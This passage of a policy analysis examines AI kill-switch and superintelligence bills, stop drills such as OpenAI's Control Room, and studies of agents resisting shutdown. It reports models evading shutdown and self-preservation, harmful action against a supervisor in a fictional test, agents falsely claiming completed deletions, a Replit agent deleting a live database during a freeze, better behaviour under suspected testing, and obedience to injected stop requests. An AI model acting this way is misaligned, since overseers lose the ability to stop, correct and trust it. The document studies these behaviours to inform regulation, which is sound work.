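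Reason points out that the sponsors, in announcing the bill, said today's models can already do both of those things. By their own description, the ban would cover current products. Some supporters may want that, but it is hard to reconcile with a separate and only temporary pause for advanced AI. The phrase "could lead to" is also vague, which matters more here than it would in a reporting rule because the penalties extend to reckless violations and reach 20 years in prison. Almost any improvement in a model's memory or planning could lead to superintelligence, in the sense that it might turn out to be a step toward it.

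Resistance to shutdown also appears in the sponsors' description. In a 3 September announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders promised to ban systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, adds that the new agency would supervise the removal of such capabilities. The ability to subvert a command doesn't separate the compliance pair. Both maintenance agents can write to the folder that holds the stop script and are able to delete a file, but only one of them tries to subvert the command.

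One argument for regulating the ability anyway is that testers can confirm it by asking the system to delete the script, whereas the system's willingness may change with the wording of a prompt or the length of a task. But the ability is hard to remove. The agent needs to delete files to do its job, so its owner would have to take away its access to that folder, which changes the agent's permissions but not the model. If the capability belongs to the model, as a rule on advanced models seems to assume, removing it might make the model worse at ordinary system administration.

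Reason reports that in November Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, and called it a priority for the next Congress. The bill he introduced in September uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

### Who orders a shutdown, what it reaches, and when

In their October 2026 Lawfare article, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier object that proposals for AI kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who pulls the trigger, what the switch turns off, and when using it is justified. The AI Kill Switch Act's sponsors had made their case in July, so the discussion below compares the objections with the bill's text and the sponsors' earlier statements.

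Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security issues the order, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but doesn't need their agreement or a judge's. A company has 48 hours after receiving an order to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary doesn't respond within five days, the request is denied. The order stays in force in the meantime, so the company could lose a week of business before an official answers. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Defying an emergency order could cost it $20 million a day.

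The bill is clear about who decides, but whether one official should decide is still open. The sponsors argue that the government will act anyway and needs a proper process. Rep. Ted Lieu's office points to the June export order against Anthropic's models, complaining that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". That is a fair argument for a dedicated power, but it doesn't explain why a company should have to wait for the official who issued an order to review it before there is any fixed deadline for an independent decision.

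An order can range from suspending one account to shutting the technology down. If the maintenance agent misbehaves, the department could have the provider suspend the booking company's account. If it ordered the provider to stop all inference, hospitals and banks that used the same model would lose it too. The sponsors' answer is a "graduated response framework", which the bill supports by requiring action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The bill also tells the Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the option of moving customers to an earlier version, but these instructions are in the part on writing rules and aren't repeated in the part on emergency orders.

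An order may also cover too little. It binds only the covered entity, so it can't make the booking company cancel its queued job. The provider has to notify users as far as practicable, and a prompt warning could let the company's engineer cancel the job by hand. Copies of a model on other people's computers are even harder for an order to reach. A company that only publishes weights for download may not be a covered entity, since a download isn't obviously similar to a "hosted service". If a model had copied its weights to a stranger's server, the provider could switch off everything it controlled and truthfully confirm this while the copy kept running.

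The bill requires the provider to preserve the weights and its records of the system's activity. A shutdown can therefore be reversed, so a mistaken order does less harm, and investigators can study what happened.

The Secretary can issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". In the sponsors' announcement, Brad Carson, whose organisation Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bill, describes it as empowering the government to act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". That description is not quite accurate, because the bill uses "credible risk" only in listing what the Secretary must consider when writing rules about companies' own capabilities.

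The difference affects the sponsors' other example, the June order to Anthropic, which they cite as a problem the bill addresses. They describe the models' hacking abilities as very advanced. But a model that hacks extremely well and does only what its operators want hasn't sabotaged a shutdown, concealed anything or pursued an unintended goal. Under the bill, the department would have had no covered incident on which to base an order. An official worried about such a model might go back to export law.

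However, a trigger based on incidents doesn't have to require harm. Concealment and interference with a shutdown instruction both count as incidents even if nobody is hurt. SB 53's wording on loss of control requires death or injury, so it applies much later.

### Noticing the event and proving the goal

Every trigger depends on somebody noticing the event. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders states that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach. Under the AI Kill Switch Act's 15-day reporting deadline, the department might have learned of such an incident about four weeks after it began. New York's 72-hour deadline would reduce that to about 17 days, most of which would still pass before the reporting period began. A developer that monitors its agents poorly notices fewer incidents and so has fewer to report, which is an argument for combining a trigger with a duty to monitor.

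Some of the trigger's conditions are much harder to prove than others. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, summarises the bill's loss-of-control scenario as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer didn't intend. The bill's actual wording is harder to satisfy because it requires the technology to pursue an unintended *goal*.

Suppose the maintenance agent deletes the stop script so that the website stays up. The booking company intended the goal of a healthy website and objects only to the means. The agent's provider could argue that there was no unintended goal and so no loss-of-control scenario, even though subverting a shutdown mechanism is one of the bill's own examples. The department would answer that the examples show what Congress meant, or that avoiding shutdown had become a goal in itself. Both replies are reasonable, but the provider's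 duty to report a deleted stop script should not depend on the agent's ultimate goal.

The phrase "intended by the developer or operator" is also ambiguous when the two intend different things. If a criminal uses an AI agent to attack a hospital, the operator intends the attack and the developer doesn't. A goal "not intended by the developer or operator" most naturally means one that neither of them intended, so the attack would be misuse, not loss of control. If the phrase also covered goals that only one of them intended, the department could order a shutdown over nearly every crime committed with a large model.

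The item on concealment includes hiding an "intention". To prove this, the department would have to show that the model had an intention and hid it from a monitoring system. Evidence might come from the model's written reasoning or from its behaviour across many similar situations, and experiments on shutdown resistance use both. A company could answer that the text a model writes before acting isn't a reliable account of why it acted. Concealment of an *action* is much easier to prove. If the server's log shows that the agent deleted a file, but the agent reported to its monitor that it deleted nothing, an investigator can compare the two records.

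The same is true of changing safety restrictions without authorisation, and proving it requires a record of the old settings, the new ones and who had permission to change them. These parts of the AI Kill Switch Act would work even if nobody agreed on whether a language model has goals. A court could apply them to the maintenance agent using the server log, the list of permissions and the time the engineer gave the order to stop.

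## Showing that a real system can be stopped

A court can use server logs to work out whether an agent interfered with a past shutdown, but an inspector, a buyer or the company running the agent usually needs to know beforehand whether a stop will work and whether the agent will accept it. The available evidence consists of design documents, timed stop drills, behavioural tests and incident records. Documents and drills mostly concern interruptibility, while behavioural tests are the main evidence about corrigibility.

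### Design documents

A design document can show that the design includes a stop control, who may use it and what it should stop. For the booking site's maintenance agent, it would list every key, sub-agent and queued job, with the command that ends each one. An inspector can find gaps in the list without running anything. If it has no command for cancelling jobs that the cloud provider has accepted, the inspector shouldn't expect the stop control to prevent the 3 a.m. job. But a complete list doesn't prove that the commands work, or that the engineers built what they described.

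A safety case goes further, because it is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. That problem is smaller for a stop control than for a model's behaviour, because processes, keys and job queues are ordinary software that engineers can specify and check.

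Many products lack even a public description of how to stop them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that run autonomously had none: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms only let customers stop all their agents at once or withdraw the deployment, so halting one faulty agent would also halt the useful ones.

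The index is based on public information and correspondence with developers, without any testing of stop controls. Some agents may therefore have undocumented controls, and a documented control may not stop sub-agents. Li and colleagues found no documented way to suspend a live run in any of the five agents they compared. That is consistent with the count of 20, because the index counts a control that ends a run, whereas a suspended run can resume.

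### Timed stop drills

In a stop drill, someone orders a halt while the system is doing realistic work, and others measure how long each part takes to stop. A drill could check the claim in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes that central system, says the system connects every research job that runs a model, including agents in training and evaluation.

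A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes the steps. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training. When a job has to stop, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the inference engine checks whether the job still has permission to run and rejects the request if it doesn't. A cache in this permission check causes the delay of up to 35 seconds, which OpenAI is trying to shorten.

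If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the engine rejects all requests that Control Room governs until the system is working again. Engineers call this failing closed. Damaging the stop control therefore stops the jobs, but an ordinary fault also stops jobs that were running properly. A research laboratory can tolerate these interruptions more easily than a hospital could.

The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop, so they don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) mentions an alert at OpenAI that didn't lead to the expected stop. If no one reads an alert for an hour, the job can run for an hour and 35 seconds.

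The 35-second figure also covers only the model's output. An agent that makes a tool call every two seconds could make 17 more calls in that time. Stopping the output wouldn't necessarily undo those calls, end commands that are already running, or cancel work that outside services have accepted. The figure also applies to OpenAI's research systems, and 凤凰网 reports that its public services use a separate, more centralised arrangement. The booking company therefore can't assume that an agent using OpenAI's public service would stop within 35 seconds.

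The company's own drill would need to time model output, sub-agents and queued jobs separately, because an average would hide a failure to stop one of them. Suppose its engineers let the maintenance agent start two sub-agents and queue a harmless job with the cloud provider, and then order a stop. Model output ends after 20 seconds and the last sub-agent exits after 50, but the harmless job still runs at its scheduled time, which shows that the company can't stop queued jobs.

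The measurements should come from server logs and the provider's job list, not from the agent's own report. Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which an agent reported completing a task when the state of the system showed that it had not. In one kind of case, an agent claimed to have deleted confidential information that was still accessible.

### The 2025 experiments

A shutdown drill on the program around the model can succeed whether or not the model cooperates, so researchers testing corrigibility have to leave the model some opportunity to carry on.

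The best-known experiment of this kind began in 2025. As Thorstad describes it, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

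Resistance rates changed sharply with the wording of the instructions. When models were told to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instructions made clear that it should shut down even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown had priority over "literally any other instruction."

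Thorstad thinks these results support only modest conclusions. The experiment used one kind of task, nothing harmful was at stake, and most of the resistance that remained after clearer instructions came from one model. A team at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by giving them clearer instructions, including how to carry out the shutdown. It didn't return when the team told the models that a more capable system would replace them.

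Developers also publish tests in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. Thorstad describes a test from Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude 4, set in a fictional company. The model learned from emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down, and it took harmful action to prevent this. A broader study tested 16 models in similar scenarios. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence for self-preservation weakly positive. It notes that the scenarios made harmful action the only way for a model to keep its goal, so they may have tested problem-solving instead of self-preservation.

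Even a thorough system card may not cover the product a customer runs. Staufer and colleagues found cards for the agent itself, not just the underlying model, for only four of the 30 products they studied: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They found no disclosed internal safety results for 25 of the products and no public information on third-party testing for 23.

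### Two larger tests from 2026

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) went beyond a single task. They inserted a stop request into recorded sessions of software work and observed the model's next response. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using two benchmarks (SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2) and SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from a trusted operator.

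The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The worst result for any model on a single benchmark was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench. Wording also affected compliance. On SWE-chat, the models failed to comply 2.7% of the time when told "Stop now, please" and ordered not to continue, compared with 0.3% when told that the requesting team had cancelled the task. Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of the blunt orders.

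Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report much higher rates in *SurvAIval*. They ran 15 models through 142 scenarios, totaling 6,944 episodes. In 26.4% of episodes, the agent acted to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. Rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of the self-preservation cases, the agent's user didn't get the outcome they needed.

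Gemini 3.1 Pro failed at most 1.1% of the time in Biyani and colleagues' three main sets of tests. The two results may differ because someone orders the agent to stop in *ShutdownMod*, whereas in *SurvAIval* a simulated person leaves the agent to decide about itself and, in many scenarios, says nothing more. An agent may obey an order to stop even if it wouldn't have chosen to stop on its own. *ShutdownMod* is the closer test for a law requiring agents to accept a stop instruction. *SurvAIval* is more relevant to a company that lets an agent decide when to hand over its work.

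Some of the behaviour that Zhang and colleagues count is also fairly benign. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61%, but in 43% of those cases it handed the decision back to the human. They count this as delay because the human had already delegated the decision, but they acknowledge that deferring can be reasonable. Someone worried about control might prefer an agent that defers in this way.

Their results also suggest that testing shutdown alone is too narrow. Agents showed self-preservation most often, in 69% of episodes, when deciding whether to give up access or computing power. The rate for shutdown decisions was near the middle of the range. An agent could therefore pass a shutdown test and still do badly when its operator tries to reduce its permissions, which is also a form of correction. Testers also have to check the tool log, because in 43% of the self-preservation cases the agent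 appeared to comply in conversation but hadn't taken the step it promised.

### Why a model might keep going

The models' drive to finish their task explains much of the 2025 result. As Thorstad points out, they had no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. Many agents in *ShutdownMod* also gave finishing the task as their reason. In one test, Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine but asked for a delay because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted".

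Others blame ambiguous instructions. When a model is told both to finish its work and to shut down, it may be unclear which has priority, and the DeepMind team's results fit this explanation well. But 61% of the failures on SWE-chat came after the signature check had confirmed the request. Not all of the SWE-chat failures were resistance, since in 18.5% of them the agent agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. If an instruction does remove the behaviour, that shows only that the model follows that instruction, and it might still fail to stop when the request is worded differently.

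Some evidence also points to self-preservation. Zhang and colleagues had agents do the same work in scenarios where a good result would lead to the agent's replacement and deletion, and in scenarios where it wouldn't. Agents acted against the user's interests in 24% of episodes when their replacement was at stake and in 5% when it wasn't. When the threat was restriction instead of permanent deletion, cases in which agents cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3% of episodes, while cases in which they cited the task stayed at 12%.

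However, agents also protected other things. When Zhang and colleagues asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory, it showed self-preservation in 10% of episodes. The figure rose to 54% when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Researchers at the University of California, who studied models that protect other models from shutdown, suggest another possible explanation, which is that models may imitate patterns in human writing about protecting others (Fortune, April 2026).

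These experiments can't settle why a model behaves as it does, since its stated reason may not be the real one. But the explanations suggest different remedies. Clear priorities may be enough for an agent that is trying to complete its task, while an agent that responds to the threat of deletion may behave better if the operator restricts it instead of deleting it. A legal duty to accept a stop can apply in either case.

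### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a system fails to stop with probability *p*, and each trial is independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials with no failures, a failure rate of 1% or more is unlikely, but 0.5% is still quite possible.

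| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures per million stop orders at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | 100 |

If 0.1% of stop orders fail, a service with a million sessions a day and a stop order in every session would have 1,000 failures a day. If people order a stop in only one session in a hundred, it would have ten. Whether ten is acceptable depends on what the agents can do before someone halts them another way.

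A single failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n. One failure in 3,000 trials is therefore compatible with a rate of 0.16%, and the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring the bound back to 0.1%. Discarding the failed batch and starting again would invalidate the test, because a system with a true failure rate of 0.1% produces a clean batch of 3,000 about one time in 20. A company that runs enough batches will eventually get one to publish.

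The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which they often aren't. Biyani and colleagues ran 3,000 tests per model on SWE-chat, and four models had no failures: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6-Sol, Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. The simple formula gives an upper bound of 0.1% for each. But the tests came from only 50 recorded sessions, each used with six wordings at ten points. If all 60 tests from a session pass or fail together, there are effectively only 50 trials, and the bound is about 6%. The right bound is probably between the two.

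The same arithmetic applies to drills. Twelve monthly drills without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 20%. Drills are still worthwhile, because one is enough to find a fault that shows up every time, such as a missing cancellation command. Finding a rare fault, such as one that occurs only when a stop order arrives just as a sub-agent is starting, takes many more.

### A result belongs to the whole agent

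The agents' failure rates depended heavily on the signature check. Biyani and colleagues had earlier run the same stop requests without the check, using 300 responses per model on each benchmark. They also hid 32 stop requests per model in files and query results that the agent would read. These requests were unauthorised, so the agent was wrong to stop.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped on an unauthorised request |
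|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

All the figures are for Terminal-Bench tasks. Fable 5 went from no recorded failures to 23% when it had no way to check who had sent the shutdown request. Its weights hadn't changed, so the claim that Fable 5 accepts shutdown is incomplete unless it describes the tools available to the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a low failure rate in both conditions, but it also obeyed most of the unauthorised requests, so anyone who could put text in a file it read might have been able to switch it off.

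Missing tools can also change how an agent carries out an instruction. An agent studied by Shapira and colleagues had no tool for deleting an email and disabled its email client to try to protect a secret. The same model might have behaved quite differently in a test that gave it a delete tool.

An update can therefore make a result out of date. In *SurvAIval*, Gemini 4 Argon did far better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model from the same developer, with a rate of 4% compared with 64%. The next update could raise the rate again. Updates to the program around the model can also change the result. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, scheduled jobs often failed to start until they upgraded the agent software, which fixed part of the problem. A stop drill before that upgrade might have missed a scheduled job because it never ran, while a later drill with the same model could have exposed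 it.

A test record needs to identify the model version, instructions, tools, permissions and memory of the agent that passed. If the booking company gives its maintenance agent a new key or rewrites its instructions, the old result is only a reason to expect that the changed agent would pass the same test.

### When the model can recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Claude Opus 4 took a harmful action in 55.1% of samples where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that the situation was a test. This difference is a good reason to be cautious when a model passes a test, though it doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour.

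Their own experiment shows a weaker effect. Telling agents they were being evaluated reduced self-preservation only from 68% to 60%. Two of the three models whose reasoning the researchers saved showed self-preservation even though they called almost every episode a test. A failure therefore still shows that the agent can fail, but a pass might reflect only how it behaves when it suspects a test.

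Biyani and colleagues tried to make their tests harder to recognise by using real developers' sessions from SWE-chat. Two other models, acting as judges, estimated the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. They gave the benchmark transcripts average scores of about 0.95 and 0.98 and the SWE-chat transcripts 0.79. Transcripts of real use scored 0.81, so the judges couldn't reliably tell the SWE-chat tests from ordinary work. The model under test might still detect signs of a test that the judges missed.

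*ShutdownMod* has another limitation that realism alone can't fix. Its tests always send the stop request, so an agent that would have persuaded its operator never to send one gets a perfect score. The tests also block the agent's commands and record only its reply, so a separate drill has to establish that every process would end after the agent accepts shutdown.

### Incident records

An incident record can prove that a control failed under real conditions. The July 2026 breach, for example, showed that a test environment hadn't contained OpenAI's agents. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had hacked four unnamed services as well as Hugging Face, and that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. To assess a stop control, investigators need the times of the alert, the decision, the order, the last model output and the last effect on an outside service. Without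 these times, they can't tell whether the system was slow to stop or people were slow to decide to stop it.

Incident records don't give a failure rate unless someone also counts the stops that worked. An empty record may mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody was looking. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 agents they studied offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when users reached a usage limit, so a company relying on one of those agents might have an empty record for either reason.

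The booking company could solve this by logging every stop order and checking each time whether any process, key or queued job remained active. Everyday stops would then count as trials of the deployed agent, and the model would have fewer signs that it was being tested. After 3,000 stops without a failure, the same formula would give an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate. But most everyday stops are probably easy ones, given when the agent is idle or nearly finished. The company would still need drills for the night when the site is down and an engineer tells the agent to stop halfway through a repair.

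## Writing a definition that tracks the property

A company can use drills and logs to check whether its agent stops. A legislature has to decide which companies must run these checks and how to word the requirement. It could include the ability to stop in the definition, or keep the definition broad and require that ability in a separate provision.

### Whether the scope should mention stopping at all

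The staff of California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued for simple, broad definitions in their analysis of SB 1106. They argued that a company has to know whether a law applies to it, and nobody should have to "parse highly technical questions about system design" to find out. Technical terms also become obsolete as developers change their methods, so a durable definition describes what a system does rather than how. The staff also consider it easier to narrow a broad definition than to widen a narrow one, because a later law can add a term such as "covered AI system".

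The staff support that last argument by pointing out that California's definition of AI already appears in 13 sections of the state's codes. Widening it would change all 13, including any that impose fines, while adding a narrower term to one section would change only that section.

A definition can be too broad. Weitzel (2025), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed one hundred definitions of AI and found that a quarter of the jurisdictions surveyed use one that would treat a sundial as AI. The word "autonomy" excludes very little, because even a program that displays a picture of a dog sets about two million pixels without the user choosing any of them. Weitzel suggests requiring "substantial" autonomy, or naming the decision that matters, such as "autonomy over termination" in a law on recruitment. Requiring "substantial" autonomy would exclude the dog-picture program but would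 not distinguish a maintenance agent with a stop command from one without, since both work through the night alone.

Schuett (2019) argues in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* that legislators should not use the term "AI" to set a law's scope. Schuett derives six requirements for a legal definition from EU and US legal principles and good drafting practice. The definition should exclude cases that need no regulation, include all cases that do, and be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. "Practicable" means that people can apply the definition with little effort, using information they typically have. Schuett judges that existing definitions of AI fail the first three requirements.

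Schuett would start from the risk and define its main causes, which may be a technical approach, an application or a capability. For example, a regulation on "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning" combines an application with a technical approach because neither is enough alone. A capability is not enough alone either, because a vending machine and an industrial robot can both move objects but pose very different risks.

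This method works less well for control. Schuett lists safe interruption among the problems of reinforcement learning and defines the technique for lawmakers who want to address them. But Orseau and Armstrong showed that some reinforcement learning methods teach a robot to avoid interruption and others don't, so the definition would cover both kinds. For loss of control, Schuett suggests "automated decision-making", the ability to make decisions without human involvement. But people may still be able to stop a system that has this ability.

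A drafter could instead name the property and regulate "software that its operator cannot stop". This wording is easy to understand and doesn't depend on any technology. But it includes a harmless nightly backup that has no cancel command, and it leaves out an agent that tries to resist a stop and fails. It is precise only if the law defines what counts as a complete stop. Practicability is the biggest problem, because a company would need a stop drill to find out whether the law applied, and the next software update could change the answer. A broad definition with a duty to provide a stop would require the same drill, but the company would know beforehand that it had to run one.

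The committee's staff expect later laws to narrow the broad term. Schuett calls the AI definition in the EU's 2021 proposal an "empty shell" because the attached lists of techniques and high-risk uses determined what the proposal covered. Both approaches lead to a narrower list of what the law regulates, but Schuett and the staff disagree over whether a broad label above that list is useful. The staff have the better argument for a code in which many laws share terms.

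### Measuring agency inside the model

Another possibility is to regulate a measured quantity. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring a system's *agency*, which they treat as separate from its intelligence. They divide it into three dimensions:

- **Preference rigidity** is how consistently the system keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding across tasks.
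- **Independent operation** is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking for clarification.
- **Goal persistence** is how steadily it pursues a goal despite obstacles, changing its strategy when the first attempt fails.

The method examines the model's internal state rather than its answers. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can train a *linear probe*, which is essentially a weighted sum of those numbers, to estimate how strongly the model represents some concept. Earlier researchers used probes to read and adjust a chatbot's picture of its user's age, gender, education and social status. Boddy and Joseph would apply the technique to agency:

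1. Researchers write multi-step scenarios for each dimension and use them to train the probes.
2. A "reader" probe scores how strongly the dimension is present, and a "control" probe supplies the direction in which to push the numbers.
3. Someone sets a target score between −1 and 1, such as low persistence.
4. While the agent runs, a controller pushes the numbers in that direction until the reader's score approaches the target.

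The push at layer ℓ for dimension *d* is:

h_ℓ ← h_ℓ + α_d · v_{d,ℓ}

Here h is the list of numbers, v is the direction, and α is the size of the push. An α of 1 moves the reader's raw score by one standard deviation, measured on calibration scenarios. Boddy and Joseph call these controls "agency sliders".

Regulators could then require tests before release, set lower limits for sensitive uses and forbid agency above a ceiling, and insurers could charge more for riskier settings. A slider also allows finer control than a ban. Even if an agent learns to give reassuring answers, it may find its internal state harder to disguise.

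Boddy and Joseph present no experimental results for the proposal, and they acknowledge that it needs validation and that the three dimensions are only a starting point. Even if the probes worked perfectly, they couldn't separate the stop-control pair or the reach pair, because the model is the same whether or not the company has a stop command and whether or not that command cancels queued jobs.

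The compliance pair is more promising, but goal persistence covers both technical obstacles and attempts to stop the agent. An agent that compresses old images when deleting logs doesn't free enough space is persistent, and so is an agent that deletes the stop script. Boddy and Joseph suggest that agents in critical infrastructure could have low rigidity and independence but high persistence, for reliability. If the probe doesn't distinguish a full disk from a stop order, that setting could make an agent harder to stop where a failed stop would do the most damage. A probe trained on scenarios in which someone orders a stop or a correction would come closer to measuring corrigibility.

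A legal limit would also need a unit that means the same thing for every model. Suppose moving the slider by one standard deviation cuts the rate of failed stops from 10% to 2% in one model, but only from 10% to 9% in another. A regulator would have to check each model's slider against behavioural tests, and could then write the limit in terms of those tests.

A probe also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which the booking company doesn't have if it rents the model from a provider. If the company hosts the model on servers that the agent maintains, the slider is one more setting that the agent might change. At present, a probe score would be more useful as supporting evidence in a safety case than as the boundary in a statute.

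### Scope, trigger or duty

Suppose a law applies only to systems that their operators cannot stop. The booking company could escape it by adding a button that ends the main program, even if the job queued for 3 a.m. still goes ahead. Inspectors would then have no reason to test the button, because the law would no longer apply. The law would also discourage drills, because a company that ran one and found a fault would take on legal duties that a competitor with an untested button avoids.

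The opposite wording, which covers only systems under human control, excludes the worst case, a rogue system. Weitzel finds this mistake in "human-defined objectives", since a system pursuing other goals would fall outside the law meant to constrain it. The word "can" probably prevents that result in Mississippi's definition, but a drafter needn't take the risk. Weitzel makes the same objection to "explicit or implicit objectives", reading an implicit objective as one that an explicit objective implies. The European Commission's wider reading, which includes objectives that people deduce from a system's behaviour, largely answers this objection for the EU AI Act. The US standards agency NIST avoids the dispute by referring only to "a given set of objectives".

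A duty to provide a stop avoids both problems. If the law covers the maintenance agent because of what it can do, and requires its operator to be able to stop it, the company without a stop is still covered and is breaking the law. The main argument against a general duty is the burden, since a small firm might have to run drills on a script that renames photographs. A drafter can reduce that burden by limiting the duty to software that can spend money or make changes that are hard to reverse. The stop belongs in the definition mainly where meeting the definition brings a benefit, as with Germany's permission for driverless cars.

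The duty can require a result or only care, two forms that Reed and colleagues compare in existing regulation. "Halt the agent within 60 seconds" requires a result, so a court doesn't have to decide what a careful operator would have done about an unpredictable agent. "Take reasonable steps to halt the agent" requires only care. Reed and colleagues warn that a duty to achieve a result often becomes something like due diligence once a regulator publishes guidance, because the regulator is then more lenient with firms that followed it. Some leniency is fair, since even a good stop control will occasionally fail. The law can base the size of a fine on how careful the company was and still require it to repair a failed stop control in every case.

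Resistance works better as a trigger because it happens during a run. But a duty to report resistance has to come with a duty to keep logs because, as Reed and colleagues point out, a firm that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance. The law should also treat a company that reports a failed attempt more leniently than one that hides it.

### Capability, disposition or event

A clause about resistance can describe what an agent is able to do, what it tends to do, or what it did. The maintenance agent is able to delete the stop script because it has permission to delete files. It may also tend to delete the script when someone orders a stop, and it tried to delete it at 2:14 one morning.

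Capability is the easiest criterion to check, and it is suitable for deciding who has to provide a way to stop an agent. But, as with the proposed ban on superintelligence, it doesn't distinguish agents that comply with a stop command from those that resist.

Corrigibility is a disposition, so a clause about disposition would be the most direct. The drafter would have to specify the circumstances, as Thorstad does in restating the shutdown problem. Without them, "accepts instructions to stop" could include an instruction from a stranger, or one given while the agent is halfway through moving a database. A workable clause might require an agent to accept an authorised person's instruction to stop in at least 999 of 1,000 trials, on tasks like its real work and with the tools it will have in real use. Even then, the result would apply only to the version tested, and the agent might have recognised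 that it was being tested.

An event is the easiest thing to prove afterwards. The committee's staff recount a 2025 case in which an AI agent from the software company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", when nobody was supposed to change anything. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When its user asked what had happened, the agent said it had panicked. Proving the freeze order and the deletion would be enough to apply a clause about acting contrary to an instruction, without anyone having to decide whether a language model can panic.

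The weakness of an event clause is that it applies only after an event has occurred, although including failed attempts gives some warning. A regulator that wants earlier warning can require that a system's disposition be tested before release, and use events to find out what the tests missed.

### Who must be able to stop it

Making one party responsible would tell an injured customer or a regulator whom to pursue, but no one party has both the knowledge and the control. Reed and colleagues point out that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, and that users, who know their own plans, may know nothing of those weaknesses. Control is also divided among different parties, so Perez proposes a duty, at each point where someone could halt the system, to maintain the ability to do so.

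The two approaches can work together if the operator is responsible for stopping the agent completely and must get the help it needs from its suppliers. UK financial regulation already does something similar for outsourced computing. It requires firms to ensure that their suppliers disclose problems and cooperate with the regulator, and suppliers have responded by offering contract terms for financial firms. A small hotel website has less bargaining power than a bank, so a law on agents might have to impose some duties directly on model and cloud providers.

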